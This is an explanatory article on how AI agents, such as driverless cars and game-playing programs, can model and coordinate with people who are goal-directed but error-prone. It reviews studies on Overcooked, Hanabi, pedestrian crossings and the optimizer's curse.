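# How agents can collaborate with people who are irrational but goal-directed

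## What does it mean to work with someone irrational but goal-directed?

Human–agent interaction is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies programs and robots that choose their own actions while people act alongside them. These programs and robots, called agents, include driverless cars, home assistants and negotiation software. An agent's human partner usually has a purpose, often makes mistakes, and changes course after seeing what the agent does.

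*Irrational, but Adaptive and Goal Oriented* (2022), a short position paper by the computer scientist Amos Azaria, gives the example of a driverless car approaching a pedestrian who is hurrying for a bus. Driving software may predict her next positions to avoid a collision without including any information about the bus, even though her wish to catch it explains most of what she is about to do. She may go about this badly, by misjudging the car's speed or by watching the bus instead of the road. Her behaviour also depends on how she expects the car to act. If she has learned that cars like this one always stop, she may step out sooner than she would in front of a taxi.

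The last two points are distinct, because her reaction to the car isn't a human failing. A pedestrian with perfect judgement would still want to catch the bus, and would take advantage of an over-cautious car more reliably than a confused pedestrian would.

Some evidence suggests that people do react this way. In the crossing experiment behind *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, participants broke the rules more often in front of automated cars when those cars posed less risk than human drivers did. Some said they crossed "without hesitation" because they counted on the car to be passive. *Pedestrian Behavior Interacting with Autonomous Vehicles during Unmarked Midblock Multilane Crossings* (2023) reports that people stepped into the road at once when a signal showed that the car had detected them and would stop. They waited longer when the traffic included groups of cars that would not stop.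 But the direction of the effect varies between studies. *Wait or cross?* (2026) lists an earlier Australian questionnaire whose 493 respondents were more willing to cross in front of automated vehicles, and an earlier experiment in Versailles whose 60 participants hesitated longer in front of them.

Companies react in turn by changing how their cars behave. In the Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), a director at the robotaxi company Waymo says that overly passive cars disrupt traffic and that the company has been making its cars "confidently assertive". One startled pedestrian had already inferred that the programming must have changed.

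### Goals, errors and models

A utility function assigns each outcome a number that measures how much a person or agent wants it. Money is a poor substitute for utility. Azaria gives the example of someone for whom a total wealth of $1,000,000 is worth only twice as much as $100,000.

A perfectly rational person would maximise expected utility with every action. Real people are boundedly rational, which means they pursue their goals with limited knowledge, attention, time and self-control, so they often miss the best action. The economist Herbert Simon, who introduced the idea, held that people "satisfice", or take the first option that is good enough (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, *(Ir)rationality in AI*, 2023). This can work very well. For example, a player can catch a ball by watching it while running, without calculating its trajectory. Other departures from rationality are harder to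 defend. The wording of a choice can sway people, and they may not know their own preferences. They are also inconsistent. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016), a survey of agents that negotiate and argue with people, warns that the same person may decide differently in similar situations.

To plan around such a partner, an agent needs a human model, which is a rule or learned function that gives the probability of each human action in each situation. The agent can then compute a best response, the behaviour that earns the highest expected reward if the person acts as the model predicts.

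Suppose the car's designers award 10 points for driving past while the pedestrian waits, 4 points for slowing down whatever she does, and −50 points for an emergency stop because she stepped out. If the human model gives a 95% chance that she waits, holding speed is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 7 points, so it is the best response. The two options are worth the same if the chance is 90%. Now suppose pedestrians discover that the car always manages its emergency stop, and the share who wait drops to 80%. Holding speed is now worth −2 points. When a plan optimised against an inaccurate human model earns less than the model predicts, as it does here, the shortfall is called overestimation bias.

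The encounter is also general-sum, meaning the two parties' goals are neither identical nor opposed. A collision would be bad for both the car and the pedestrian, but she benefits from a delay that makes the car's passengers arrive later.

Most real interactions involve many choices in a row. The usual way to write these down is a Markov decision process, which Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2022) set out in *Modeling Human Behavior*. States describe the situation at a given moment: where the car and the pedestrian are, how fast each is moving, whether the bus has arrived. Actions are the agent's options, such as braking or holding speed. Transition probabilities say how likely each next state is, given the present state and the chosen action. Rewards are the points that the agent collects along the way. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and the agent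 looks for the policy with the highest expected total

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where the discount γ, usually a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The designer can model the human in this scheme in two ways. One is to treat her as a second decision-maker, so that the next state depends on both her actions and the agent's. The other is to treat her as part of the environment and include her behavior in the transition probabilities. The second option is much easier to compute with, but the transition probabilities stay fixed while the agent learns, and her behavior may change.

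### What Azaria thinks existing agents leave out

Azaria sorts existing agents by how they treat the human. Many designers assume that the human's goals are either the same as the agent's or directly opposed to them (a zero-sum game). The human's utility function is then either identical to the agent's or its negative, so designers don't have to find out what the person wants. But the resulting agent ignores anything else the person cares about.

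Other designers fit a fixed human model to recorded behaviour and have the agent plan around it, but this leaves out the reasons for the behaviour. A model of how people cross a road on the way to a bus may fail on people with a different errand, and a model without goals needs far more data to cover the same situations. It also doesn't account for people changing their behaviour once the agent is on the road. Azaria imagines a car that stops on a highway whenever someone seems about to cross. People would start crossing highways, and some children would make the car stop for fun.

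A third group of agents learns by trial and error which action yields the most reward in each state, treating the human as part of the environment. Such an agent could learn how people adapt from training with real people, who would adapt as it trained. But training takes more interaction than people can supply, so developers run it in simulation, where the simulated people adapt only if they are designed to.

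Azaria adds that all of these approaches produce completely selfish agents, which seems too strong. Designers can include a pedestrian's waiting time in the car's reward, and the car will then save her time. But they have to know how much she minds waiting, so Azaria's main complaint, that somebody has to represent what the human wants, still applies.

### Two games with a shared score

Much of the experimental work uses games in which all players receive the same score, an assumption Azaria rejects. Two of these games come up very often.

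Overcooked is a video game about chefs in a shared kitchen. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version for research. Two players share a small grid, where each can move in four directions, stand still or interact with whatever is in front of them. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each delivery earns both players 20 points. The layouts make this difficult. In one cramped kitchen the players keep bumping into each other, and in another neither can finish a soup alone.

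Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players, which Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) proposed as a test for AI in *The Hanabi Challenge*. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they can see everyone's cards except their own. The team tries to build five stacks, one per colour, each running from 1 to 5. On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint identifies all of a partner's cards of one colour or one rank and uses one of eight shared tokens, which the team can regain by discarding. The team loses one of its three lives for each wrong play. The final score is the number of cards in the stacks, at most 25, or zero if the team loses all its lives.

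Hanabi players get too few hints to describe every card, so good players read meaning into the choice of hint. If a partner points out a single red card, that card is probably playable now. This reading is a convention, one of several workable ways to coordinate, and it succeeds only if both players follow it. Programs that train together can settle on conventions no person would guess. Carroll and colleagues mention Hanabi agents that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable.

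Researchers still use both games, with changes. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found that agents mostly failed with new partners in the original Overcooked because they had met too few of its possible situations in training. Their new version gives the players different information and adds chance events. Testing with people is expensive and hard to repeat, so in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) trained human proxies for Hanabi, which are programs that imitate people and replace them in tests.

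The best recent results come from language models that write a program in advance to play the game. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), by Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, tested such programs with other programs as partners, not live people. On the new version of Overcooked, pairs of programs from separate runs scored higher than earlier methods on all six layouts. In Hanabi, the partner was a bot that follows the written conventions of human players. Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 14.87 points with this bot, and 20.25 when the model had read the conventions first.

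### Are there any fully cooperative tasks?

Azaria says that fully cooperative games do not occur in real life. He gives the example of a married couple, who share many goals but care differently about their own careers. He notes that even in a small group task, some people want to give the instructions and others want to find the solution themselves.

The example of the couple shows that two people rarely agree about everything, but they might still agree closely enough about moving a sofa. A better test would give people an explicit common score and see whether they pursue it. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) did roughly this in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*. They added tomatoes to Overcooked. In one layout the tomatoes are far away, so the highest-scoring plan is to cook only onion soup. The researchers recruited 60 volunteers across five layouts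 and, in the second stage of the study, told them to score as high as possible. Some of those in the tomato layout went for the tomatoes anyway. Agents whose training partners had all maximised the official score then tended to ruin the soup by dropping onions into pots that already held tomatoes. They averaged 0.37 to 0.41 such errors, compared with 0.21 for an agent that had trained with partners who had other preferences.

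So Azaria's claim holds up even in a game designed to be cooperative, with one reservation. Behaviour alone can't show whether a volunteer who fetches tomatoes likes tomatoes or hasn't noticed that the onions are closer, because Yu and colleagues prove that any fixed way of acting would be a sensible choice under some hidden reward. The safer conclusion is that people do not reliably maximise the score they are given.

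Shared-score tasks are still useful, as Carroll and colleagues show with two small games. In the zero-sum game, the agent plans for the worst and expects 3 points, but gets 7 because its opponent blunders. In the shared-score game, the agent expects its partner to help it reach 8 points, but the partner takes a wrong turn and both get 1, the worst result available. A person's mistakes help an opponent but hurt a teammate, and an agent that has only worked with perfect partners won't be ready for them. A shared score also rules out one explanation for a team's failure, that the rules of the game set its members against each other.

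The score in such a task can't measure how an agent treats a person who wants something else. Yu and colleagues saw this problem and also asked their volunteers to rank the agents by helpfulness.

### Azaria's seven proposals

Azaria proposes seven designs that might do better. The paper contains no new experiments, and he cites his own earlier work for only one of the designs, weighting the two utilities.

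| Proposal | What the agent does | Can the human adapt? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Acts in a simple, predictable way whatever the human does | Yes; the human does all the adapting |
| Noisy human model | Plans for a human who sometimes takes worse actions | No |
| Weighted utilities | Maximises a mixture of its own utility and the human's | Only indirectly |
| Alternating utilities | Pursues its own utility for a time, then the human's | Yes, by learning whose turn it is |
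| Iterative modelling | Plans against a model, meets people, updates the model, repeats | Yes, between rounds |
| Two-level human model | Plans against a model with one level for goals and one for actions | Yes, inside the model |
| Several human models | Compares many models and prepares for the worst or a middling prediction | No |

The entry for weighted utilities needs some explanation. The agent maximises βu(A) + (1 − β)u(H), where u(A) is its own utility, u(H) is the human's, and β is the share of weight, from 0 to 1, that it puts on itself. The human model behind this can be completely static. Azaria's argument is that when people depart from the model, they will probably depart in a direction that suits them, and an agent that already gives weight to their utility has moved part of the way to meet them. (In his account of alternating utilities he calls a β close to 1 the altruistic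 phase, which reverses his own formula.)

An agent can use several models to hedge when it is unsure which one fits the person. These models don't have to account for how people change their behaviour in response to the agent. Iterative modelling does capture such changes, because each new round of data comes from people who have interacted with the latest agent. Azaria warns that the rounds may end with both sides behaving selfishly, and he suggests combining the method with one that gives weight to the human's utility from the start.

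## What goes wrong when an agent plans against a fixed model of people?

Suppose an agent must choose between a safe action, which earns 5 points whatever the human does, and a bold one, which earns 10 points if the human yields and loses 10 otherwise. If the human yields with probability p, the bold action earns 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 points on average, so it beats the safe action when p is above 75%. People yield 90% of the time in the designers' data, so the agent expects 8 points from the bold action and chooses it.

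This figure could be too high for two reasons. People may always have yielded less than 90% of the time, and the agent may have picked the bold action because chance variation in the data made it look good. Or the figure may have been accurate until people responded to the agent's bold behavior by yielding less often. Both lead to overestimation bias, but more data of the same kind helps only with the first.

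Azaria uses one term for both. He blames the bias on the agent's failure to anticipate how people will react to it. But he also expects that adding noise to the human model will reduce the bias, and he concedes that noise does nothing about adaptation. Noise can reduce the bias, then, only if some of it has a cause other than adaptation.

### Picking the actions that the model overrates

Suppose people yield 75% of the time in each of twenty similar situations, which makes the bold and safe actions equally good. The designers have watched three people in each situation. By chance, all three will have yielded in about 42% of the situations (0.75³), or roughly eight of the twenty. A human model built from these counts predicts that people will always yield in those eight, so the agent expects 10 points from acting boldly there but will get 5 on average.

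In the other twelve situations, the model's estimate of how willing people are to yield is too low. The agent plays safe there, so it never benefits from their being more willing than predicted. The errors roughly cancel out over all twenty situations, but the agent relies on people yielding only in the eight where the estimate is too high. If the agent can also influence which situations arise, it will steer towards those eight.

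This problem isn't specific to models of people. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that someone who ranks options by estimated value and takes the top one should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. The reason is a simple inequality:

E[maxₐ Xₐ] ≥ maxₐ E[Xₐ]

Here Xₐ is the estimated value of action a, and E means the average over many repetitions. The highest estimate is, on average, at least as large as the highest true value. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates this with a learner that can stop and receive 0, or continue to a state with many actions, each of which gives a reward of −0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Stopping is better, but if the learner tries each of ten actions once, the best of them will seem to be worth about 1.4.

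Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods, which pull each estimate towards what the analyst believed before seeing the data. One simple version adds two imaginary people to every count, one who yields and one who doesn't. Three out of three then becomes four out of five, and the bold action looks worth 6 points instead of 10.

Collecting more data also shrinks these errors, but only if the model can represent the truth. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case where the model can't. A decision-maker chooses a treatment t between 0 and 1, using a model fitted to data from randomly chosen treatments. The best treatment is t₀, with outcome y_max, but the model predicts that t = 1 is best, with an outcome of (1 + t₀)y_max/2. The true outcome at t = 1 is 0. If t₀ is 0.9 and y_max is 10, the decision-maker expects 9.5 and gets 0. The model is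 accurate for randomly chosen treatments, but the optimiser always chooses t = 1, where the model fails.

Planners for driverless cars have the same difficulty. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies planners that predict the results of many possible manoeuvres and carry out the one with the highest predicted value. Such a planner tends to choose manoeuvres whose value its model overestimates. These are often ones that competent drivers seldom attempt, such as braking late, because recordings of competent driving contain few examples of what happens next. Designers can keep the planner close to the recorded driving, but then it can hardly improve on it.

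Qu and colleagues get the missing examples by staging failures in simulation. Partly trained drivers make mistakes, and an expert program labels each situation with the action it would have taken. This works for collisions because a simulator can compute them, but it is harder to simulate how people will treat an agent they have never met.

### When people change their behaviour

Suppose the designers watched thousands of people and their 90% estimate was exactly right. The agent starts acting boldly, people get used to it, and the share who yield falls to 60%. The bold action is now worth 2 points. The agent overestimated its value by 6 points and earns 3 fewer than it would have by playing safe.

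A shortfall against the prediction shows that the human model was wrong, but the agent chose the wrong action only if the true yielding rate is below 75%. If yielding had fallen only to 80%, for example, the bold action would be worth 6 points. The agent would have overestimated it by 2 points but still made the right choice.

A model of people can include their reactions and still be fixed. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh et al., 2025) tested a simulated car that planned with such a model. The model assumed that a driver would make the best response to whatever the car did, so it predicted, on the tenth merge as well as the first, that she would slow down if the car merged in front of her.

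The car's reward function favored slowing the human down and penalized collisions. Forty-five people online and ten at a steering wheel each met the car 12 times on a highway, 12 times at an intersection and 12 times at a roundabout. People often yielded at first, but by the last encounter, the online participants passed the car significantly more often and the people at the wheel got further along the road. The online roundabout results were an exception, because few people had yielded there at first.

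This is good evidence that real people's reactions can wear off. Sagheb and colleagues had the drivers at the wheel practise without the car until they scored like experts, so the change probably wasn't just better driving. But a car designed to hold people up gives them an unusually strong reason to resist. Also, the online participants chose from a menu after watching a video, which is much easier than overtaking on a real road.

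Evidence from real roads is less direct. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) used recordings from Waymo's self-driving cars to compare 706 cut-ins by drivers in front of the Waymo car with 3,172 in front of other human drivers. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo car and 9.57 metres in front of human drivers. The difference remained among cars moving at similar speeds. Gaps under 5 metres, though, were less common in front of the Waymo car.

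We can't tell from the recordings whether drivers are exploiting a car that they expect to give way or correctly judging that it brakes reliably. Alhuraish and colleagues also note that Waymo's cars keep a longer distance from the traffic ahead, which may affect the gaps that drivers take. Whatever the cause, a planner trained on gaps in human traffic would predict larger gaps than it gets, and the researchers recommend an extra buffer of at least 2 metres.

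Models fitted to how people treat each other may be wrong about how they treat an AI agent from the first encounter, before anyone has had time to adapt. The size of the error may depend on where the people live. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compares 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States, who each played a single game for money with either a person or an AI agent. The Americans cooperated less with AI agents than with people, while the Japanese participants cooperated with both equally. A model built from games between people would therefore overestimate how much the Americans cooperate with an AI agent, but would be much more accurate for the Japanese participants.

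### The single-track road game

Shapira and Azaria (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Interacting with Humans*, compared how many points agents earned with and without a human model when playing with real people. In their game, two vehicles meet on a road that is too narrow for both. The road is the upper row of a two-row grid, and the players start at opposite ends of it and have to swap places. A player can move down to the lower row to let the other pass, but can't move forward there. If they collide, the game ends and each player loses 100 points. Reaching the far end earns 30 points, and a player who is still on the way loses 1 point per turn.

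The game has two equilibria, meaning outcomes where neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. In one, the human drives straight through and the agent gives way, and in the other the roles are reversed. Each player would rather drive through, but would much rather give way than collide. Game theory doesn't determine which equilibrium a stranger will expect.

Shapira and Azaria recruited 470 people through Amazon's online job marketplace, Mechanical Turk. Each answered three questions about the rules and then played once. The simplest agents, which used no human model, were Careful, which gives way; Aggressive, which drives on; a semi-aggressive agent; and one that moved at random. Games with simple agents like these also supplied the data for the human model, which counts how often people took each action in each situation and converts the counts into probabilities.

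The other three agents planned against this model with value iteration, which starts with a rough value for every state and repeatedly recalculates it from the rewards and the values of possible next states until the values settle. They differed only in what they maximised. The selfish planner counted only its own score, and the equal-weight planner counted both players' scores equally. The third, which Shapira and Azaria call a socially aware agent, gave its own score a weight β of only 0.13. This weight came from a formula based on the accuracy of the human model and the correlation between the two players' scores.

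| Agent | What it does | Agent's average score | Human's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Gives way | −2.29 | −0.86 |
| Aggressive | Drives on | −16.27 | −18.40 |
| Semi-aggressive | Follows a less aggressive rule | −60.97 | −62.11 |
| Random | Moves at random | −59.40 | −57.62 |
| Selfish planner | Maximises its own score | −5.33 | −6.03 |
| Equal-weight planner | Maximises the sum of the scores | −2.35 | −4.09 |
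| Socially aware planner | Puts 13% of the weight on its own score | 15.87 | 17.12 |

The semi-aggressive agent did much worse than Careful or Aggressive and probably crashed in more than half of its games. One plausible explanation is that people could not tell which of the two arrangements it was following.

The selfish planner follows whichever plan earns it the most under the human model, so if the model had been accurate, another agent could have beaten the planner's own score only by luck. But the socially aware planner used the same model and earned about 21 points more. The model therefore probably overestimated the selfish plan's score, underestimated the socially aware plan's score, or both. The next table compares the three planners with Careful, which had no model and earned −2.29.

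| Planner | Earned | Difference from Careful | Equivalent in collisions per 67 games (writer's own estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | −5.33 | −3.04 | About 2 more |
| Equal-weight | −2.35 | −0.06 | None |
| Socially aware | 15.87 | +18.16 | About 9 fewer |

The last column is a rough calculation from the scores alone. A player who crashes loses 100 points and misses the 30 points for crossing, so they score about 130 points less than if they had crossed successfully. If the seven agents shared the 470 recruits equally, each agent played about 67 games, and each extra collision lowered its average score by about 2 points.

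On this estimate, only about eleven collisions separate the socially aware planner from the selfish one. The gap is probably not just luck, because Shapira and Azaria report that the socially aware planner beat every other agent at p < 0.01. The order of the agents in the middle of the table is much less meaningful, because the Careful agent, the equal-weight planner and the selfish planner are within about two collisions of each other. So the experiment doesn't show that planning against the model was worse than simply giving way, but it did no better, which is a poor result for a method that needed so much data.

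Shapira and Azaria took the results for the first five agents from their earlier paper and added the equal-weight and socially aware planners later, with a second group of recruits. If that group happened to be more patient or attentive, that could explain a few of the eleven collisions.

The game also can't separate the two causes of overestimation. Each person played only once, so unlike the drivers in Sagheb and colleagues' study, they couldn't learn from an earlier game. But they could still notice during the game that the other vehicle wasn't slowing down, and react to that. Either this reaction or errors in the counts could explain the selfish planner's low score. Shapira and Azaria say that a human model can't be expected to stay accurate once an agent optimises against it. Their formula for β assumes that the model's accuracy halves when the agent is completely selfish, but they did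 not measure this.

Their second game shows more clearly how people respond. Two players on a 10 × 10 grid have to clean up five pieces of dirt. Players lose 5 points for moving and 1 for staying put, and both get 100 points when all the dirt is gone, whoever did the work. The researchers trained a selfish agent against a neural network that predicted people's moves with 81% to 87% accuracy. The agent scored almost exactly the same as one that never moved. People playing with the selfish agent stayed put an average of 8.8 times per game, compared with 1.21 times with the socially aware agent. Some may have been punishing a lazy partner, while others may have been waiting for it to do its share.

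### Training with copies or with a model of people

Carroll and colleagues made training agents with a human model prominent in this field, though their 2019 experiments are now mainly of historical interest. At the time, the most successful game-playing agents had learned by playing against copies of themselves, a method called self-play. It had worked very well in competitive games such as Go, but Carroll and colleagues suspected that it would fail in Overcooked, where an agent's success depends on its partner.

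They collected about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They split the data in half and trained a human model on each half using behaviour cloning, in which a neural network learns to predict a person's next action from the current situation. One model was the agent's training partner, and the other was the human proxy for tests. In four of the kitchens, the agent began with self-play and gradually switched to the human model, because agents that trained with a competent human model from the start often learned to let it do all the cooking.

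In simulation, the self-play agents did very well when paired with copies of themselves but much worse with the human proxy. They struggled to match a program that simply imitated people. The agent trained with the human model scored higher.

A planning program produced the clearest case of overestimation. It did well with the human proxy when it planned with the proxy's exact model. When it planned with the other model, the two players often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing. Both models came from the same pool of players, so a fairly small error could ruin the plan. The researchers had removed all randomness from both players to make the planning manageable, which made loops harder to escape.

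In the test with real people, 60 participants each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. Overall, it beat ordinary self-play (p = 0.01) and a variant that trained with a small group of agents (p < 0.01), though by less than in simulation.

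The advantage over ordinary self-play also depends on which games are counted. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games before this analysis. In some, the player had done nothing or the game had ended early. In others, the player mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see how it would cope, since the players knew that their partner was an AI. With those games included, the advantage just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). There is a case for leaving out people who weren't trying to cook, but provoking an agent to see what happens is one way people react to agents. The children Azaria describes, who stop cars for fun, do the same.

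People's adaptation doesn't always make an agent's results worse than predicted. In the cramped kitchen, the self-play agents always took the same route to deliver a soup, even when a person was in the way. People noticed this and moved aside. The researchers suggest that this is why the self-play agents did better with people than with the human proxy, which couldn't learn. When both players share a score, people have a reason to work around an agent's habits, whereas in the yielding example they may gain by exploiting them.

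Yu and colleagues later trained models on the same recordings and found that these models reproduced only part of the range of play seen among the original players, measured by the share of soups each player delivered and the share of onions each put in the pot. An agent that trains with one such model will meet partners who divide the work in ways it has never seen.

It is also uncertain how much the agent gained from learning about people in particular. Behaviour cloning produces a more erratic partner than self-play does, so the agent may have benefited just from seeing a greater variety of situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely, partly because training with a group of agents hadn't helped. But that group had only three members. Gessler and colleagues also later found that Overcooked agents failed because they had seen too few situations, which makes the explanation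 more plausible.

Later methods vary the training partners more. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) uses a generative model to produce varied partners, with a small amount of human data to make them more like people. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies both the partners and the kitchens. It reports a study in which 73 people played with agents trained by six methods in two of the original kitchens, and the combined method coordinated with people better than the earlier ones did.

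## Can an agent stay predictable and leave the adapting to people?

An agent doesn't have to predict what people will do if its own behavior is predictable enough for them to adapt to. The simplest of Azaria's seven designs follows a fixed, visible rule whatever its partner does. Azaria calls the advantage of this design "the power of stupidity" and compares the agent to a train. Because a train can't stop suddenly, people have learned to stay off the tracks or cross them with great care.

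A predictable agent needs no model of people while it runs, but its designer still assumes that people have goals and act on them. For example, people keep off railway lines because they want to stay alive and know what a train will do. The designer only has to know which outcomes people want to avoid, which is much less than a planner would have to know to predict their next move.

A predictable agent can also follow a rule of yielding to people. A car that stops for every pedestrian is as predictable as a train, and people can adapt to it by stepping out whenever they like. Which rule serves the agent better depends on what people do once they know it.

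### What a commitment is worth

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each must give way or drive on. *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2001) uses the payoffs below, with the agent's payoff first in each pair.

| | Partner gives way | Partner drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gives way | 3, 3 | 1.5, 3.5 |
| Agent drives on | 3.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

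Each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. If neither knows what the other will do, one equilibrium is for each to give way half the time. All four outcomes are then equally likely, and each player averages 2.25 points.

Suppose the agent always drives on and its partner knows this. The partner can get 1.5 points by giving way or 1 by driving on, so a self-interested partner gives way and the agent gets 3.5. If the agent commits to giving way instead, the partner drives on and the agent gets 1.5.

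Littman and Stone turned this reasoning into a strategy called Bully. For each of its own actions i, Bully works out the partner's best response j\*(i). It then always plays the action

i\* = argmaxᵢ M₁(i, j\*(i))

where M₁ is Bully's own payoff and argmax picks out the action that makes it largest. They tested Bully in simulation with partners that learned by trial and error over 30,000 rounds. In Chicken it averaged about 3.37 points, while two of the simplest learners playing each other averaged 2.45.

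Bully averaged less than 3.5 points because the learners chose a random action 10% of the time and so drove on in about 5% of rounds. Each collision lowered Bully's score by only 2.5 points, from 3.5 to 1. If a collision left it with −100 points instead, the same 5% error rate would bring its average down to about −1.7. Driving on would then beat always giving way, which earns 1.5 points, only if the partner failed to yield in fewer than 1.9% of rounds. This fits the single-track road results, where the agent that always drove on scored lower than the one that always gave way.

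Commitment also fails if both players try it. Two Bullies collide in every round.

Driving a hard bargain doesn't help in every game, either. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Bully always defects in this game and averages 1.2 points. Littman and Stone's other strategy, Godfather, cooperates as long as its partner does and punishes any defection in the next round. It averaged 2.95 points, close to the 3 for full cooperation, with a learner that could remember its own last move, but 1.38 with one that couldn't. A fixed rule can therefore respond to the partner, but for the punishment to work, the partner has to connect it with what it did.

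### Noticing, understanding and having time to respond

Littman and Stone say that a threat works only if the agent communicates it and convinces its partner that it will follow through. The partner must also understand that complying is the better choice. On a road, people first have to notice the agent, and they need time to respond.

People don't always adapt, even when the agent is doing something ordinary. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, including 24 in which it was stopped at a stop sign or traffic light. These figures show that a driver can fail to allow for a rule that everyone knows, though not that robotaxis are unusually hard to predict, since people also rear-end human drivers. In six other crashes, someone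 hit the Waymo from behind while it was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle. Yielding may be predictable to the person in front of the car but still surprise the driver behind it.

Labelling an agent as automated doesn't necessarily help people adapt to it. In *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024), about 92% of participants let the car pass first when it did not yield. Slightly more people crossed in front of a non-yielding car when a flashing icon identified it as automated, perhaps because they assumed an automated car would stop. When cars did yield, over 90% of people started crossing only once the car had stopped or nearly stopped, which suggests that they trusted its movement more than any expectation about its programming.

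Movement can be hard to interpret too. In *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024), 200 people each watched 25 recordings of an agent moving through a 6 × 6 grid with two possible goals, and guessed which goal it was heading for. They were right 59.37% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the errors were probably unavoidable, because an agent's first few steps may lead towards both goals. Inferring a hidden goal from a few moves is also harder than learning a rule after seeing it many times.

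To make an agent easier to read, the researchers modelled how an observer might reason. The observer begins with some belief λ(g) about how likely each goal g is, and updates it after every move:

belief in g ∝ λ(g) × π(a₁ | s₁, g) × π(a₂ | s₂, g) × …

Here π(a | s, g) is the probability that an agent with goal g would take action a in situation s. One version of the model assumes the observer expects the agent to take the shortest route, and the other assumes she expects it to move the way people do, with detours and mistakes. The human-like version matched participants' guesses 57.6% of the time and the shortest-route version 49.8%, so neither predicted individual guesses well.

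The model was still useful for training. Yu and colleagues gave the agent a bonus for moves that would lead the simulated observer to the correct goal. On a larger grid, 300 people identified the goals of ordinary agents 55% to 60% of the time. They did better with agents trained to be readable, and best when the simulated observer expected human-like movement. This kind of training also improved accuracy in a test with 400 people on the small grid.

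Agents also did better in joint tasks when their goals were easy to read. Another 400 people each played 30 games in which they and an agent had to reach matching goals without talking. An agent trained with simulated partners who tried to infer its goal did better with people than one trained with partners who ignored it (p < 0.0001). In one layout, it moved upwards at the start to show that its goal was the star, and 10 of 12 people went to the star too. An agent trained with copies of itself moved downwards, which gave no clear sign of its goal, and only 5 of 13 people matched it. These samples are tiny, but the example shows how a small change in movement could make coordination easier.

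### A rule-based teammate in Hanabi

In 2021, researchers at MIT compared a rule-based and a learned teammate in Hanabi. The rule-based program, SmartBot, follows instructions a programmer wrote. The learned one was trained with Other-Play, a method meant to keep programs from developing private conventions. Both were among the strongest of their kind at the time. When paired with copies of themselves, SmartBot averaged 23.0 out of 25 and Other-Play averaged 24.1.

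Twenty-nine people played a practice game, then three games with each program. The researchers varied the order and didn't tell the players which program they were playing with. The researchers expected people to do better with Other-Play and to prefer it.

Scores with SmartBot and Other-Play did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, found it easier to understand and more reliable, and thought it was the better player. They disagreed only about which program took more mental effort to play with. Some found Other-Play undemanding because they had given up on working with it. One participant complained about a hint: "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

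The three people who reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play all gave the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot. The 19 self-described experienced players rated Other-Play much lower than the 10 novices did, but the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Experienced players probably had firmer expectations about what a hint should mean.

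The study is weaker evidence for fixed rules than it may seem. Neither program learned during the games, so people had to adapt to both, and their scores improved as they played more. The programs differed in that SmartBot's habits made sense to people. A learned agent whose conventions were easier to follow might have been just as popular, and the study tested only one program of each type.

The result also dates from 2021, and learned agents have changed a great deal since then. Chirra and colleagues tested Hanabi programs in 2026, but not with human partners, so we don't know whether people would like those programs better than SmartBot.

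### When the rule is to give way

Hanabi players share a score, so they have no reason to take advantage of a predictable partner, but people on a road often do. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball argues that pedestrians will be able to cross "with impunity" in front of cautious automated cars, as long as the cars have room to brake. Pedestrians today usually wait because a human driver might be drunk or distracted.

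The size of that doubt matters. In an example from *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, a pedestrian loses 1 point by waiting, gains 1 by crossing safely and loses vastly more in a crash. She should step out only if she is more than 99.8% sure that the car will stop. Few people could be that sure about a driver they don't know, but they might be that sure about a car they have seen stop hundreds of times.

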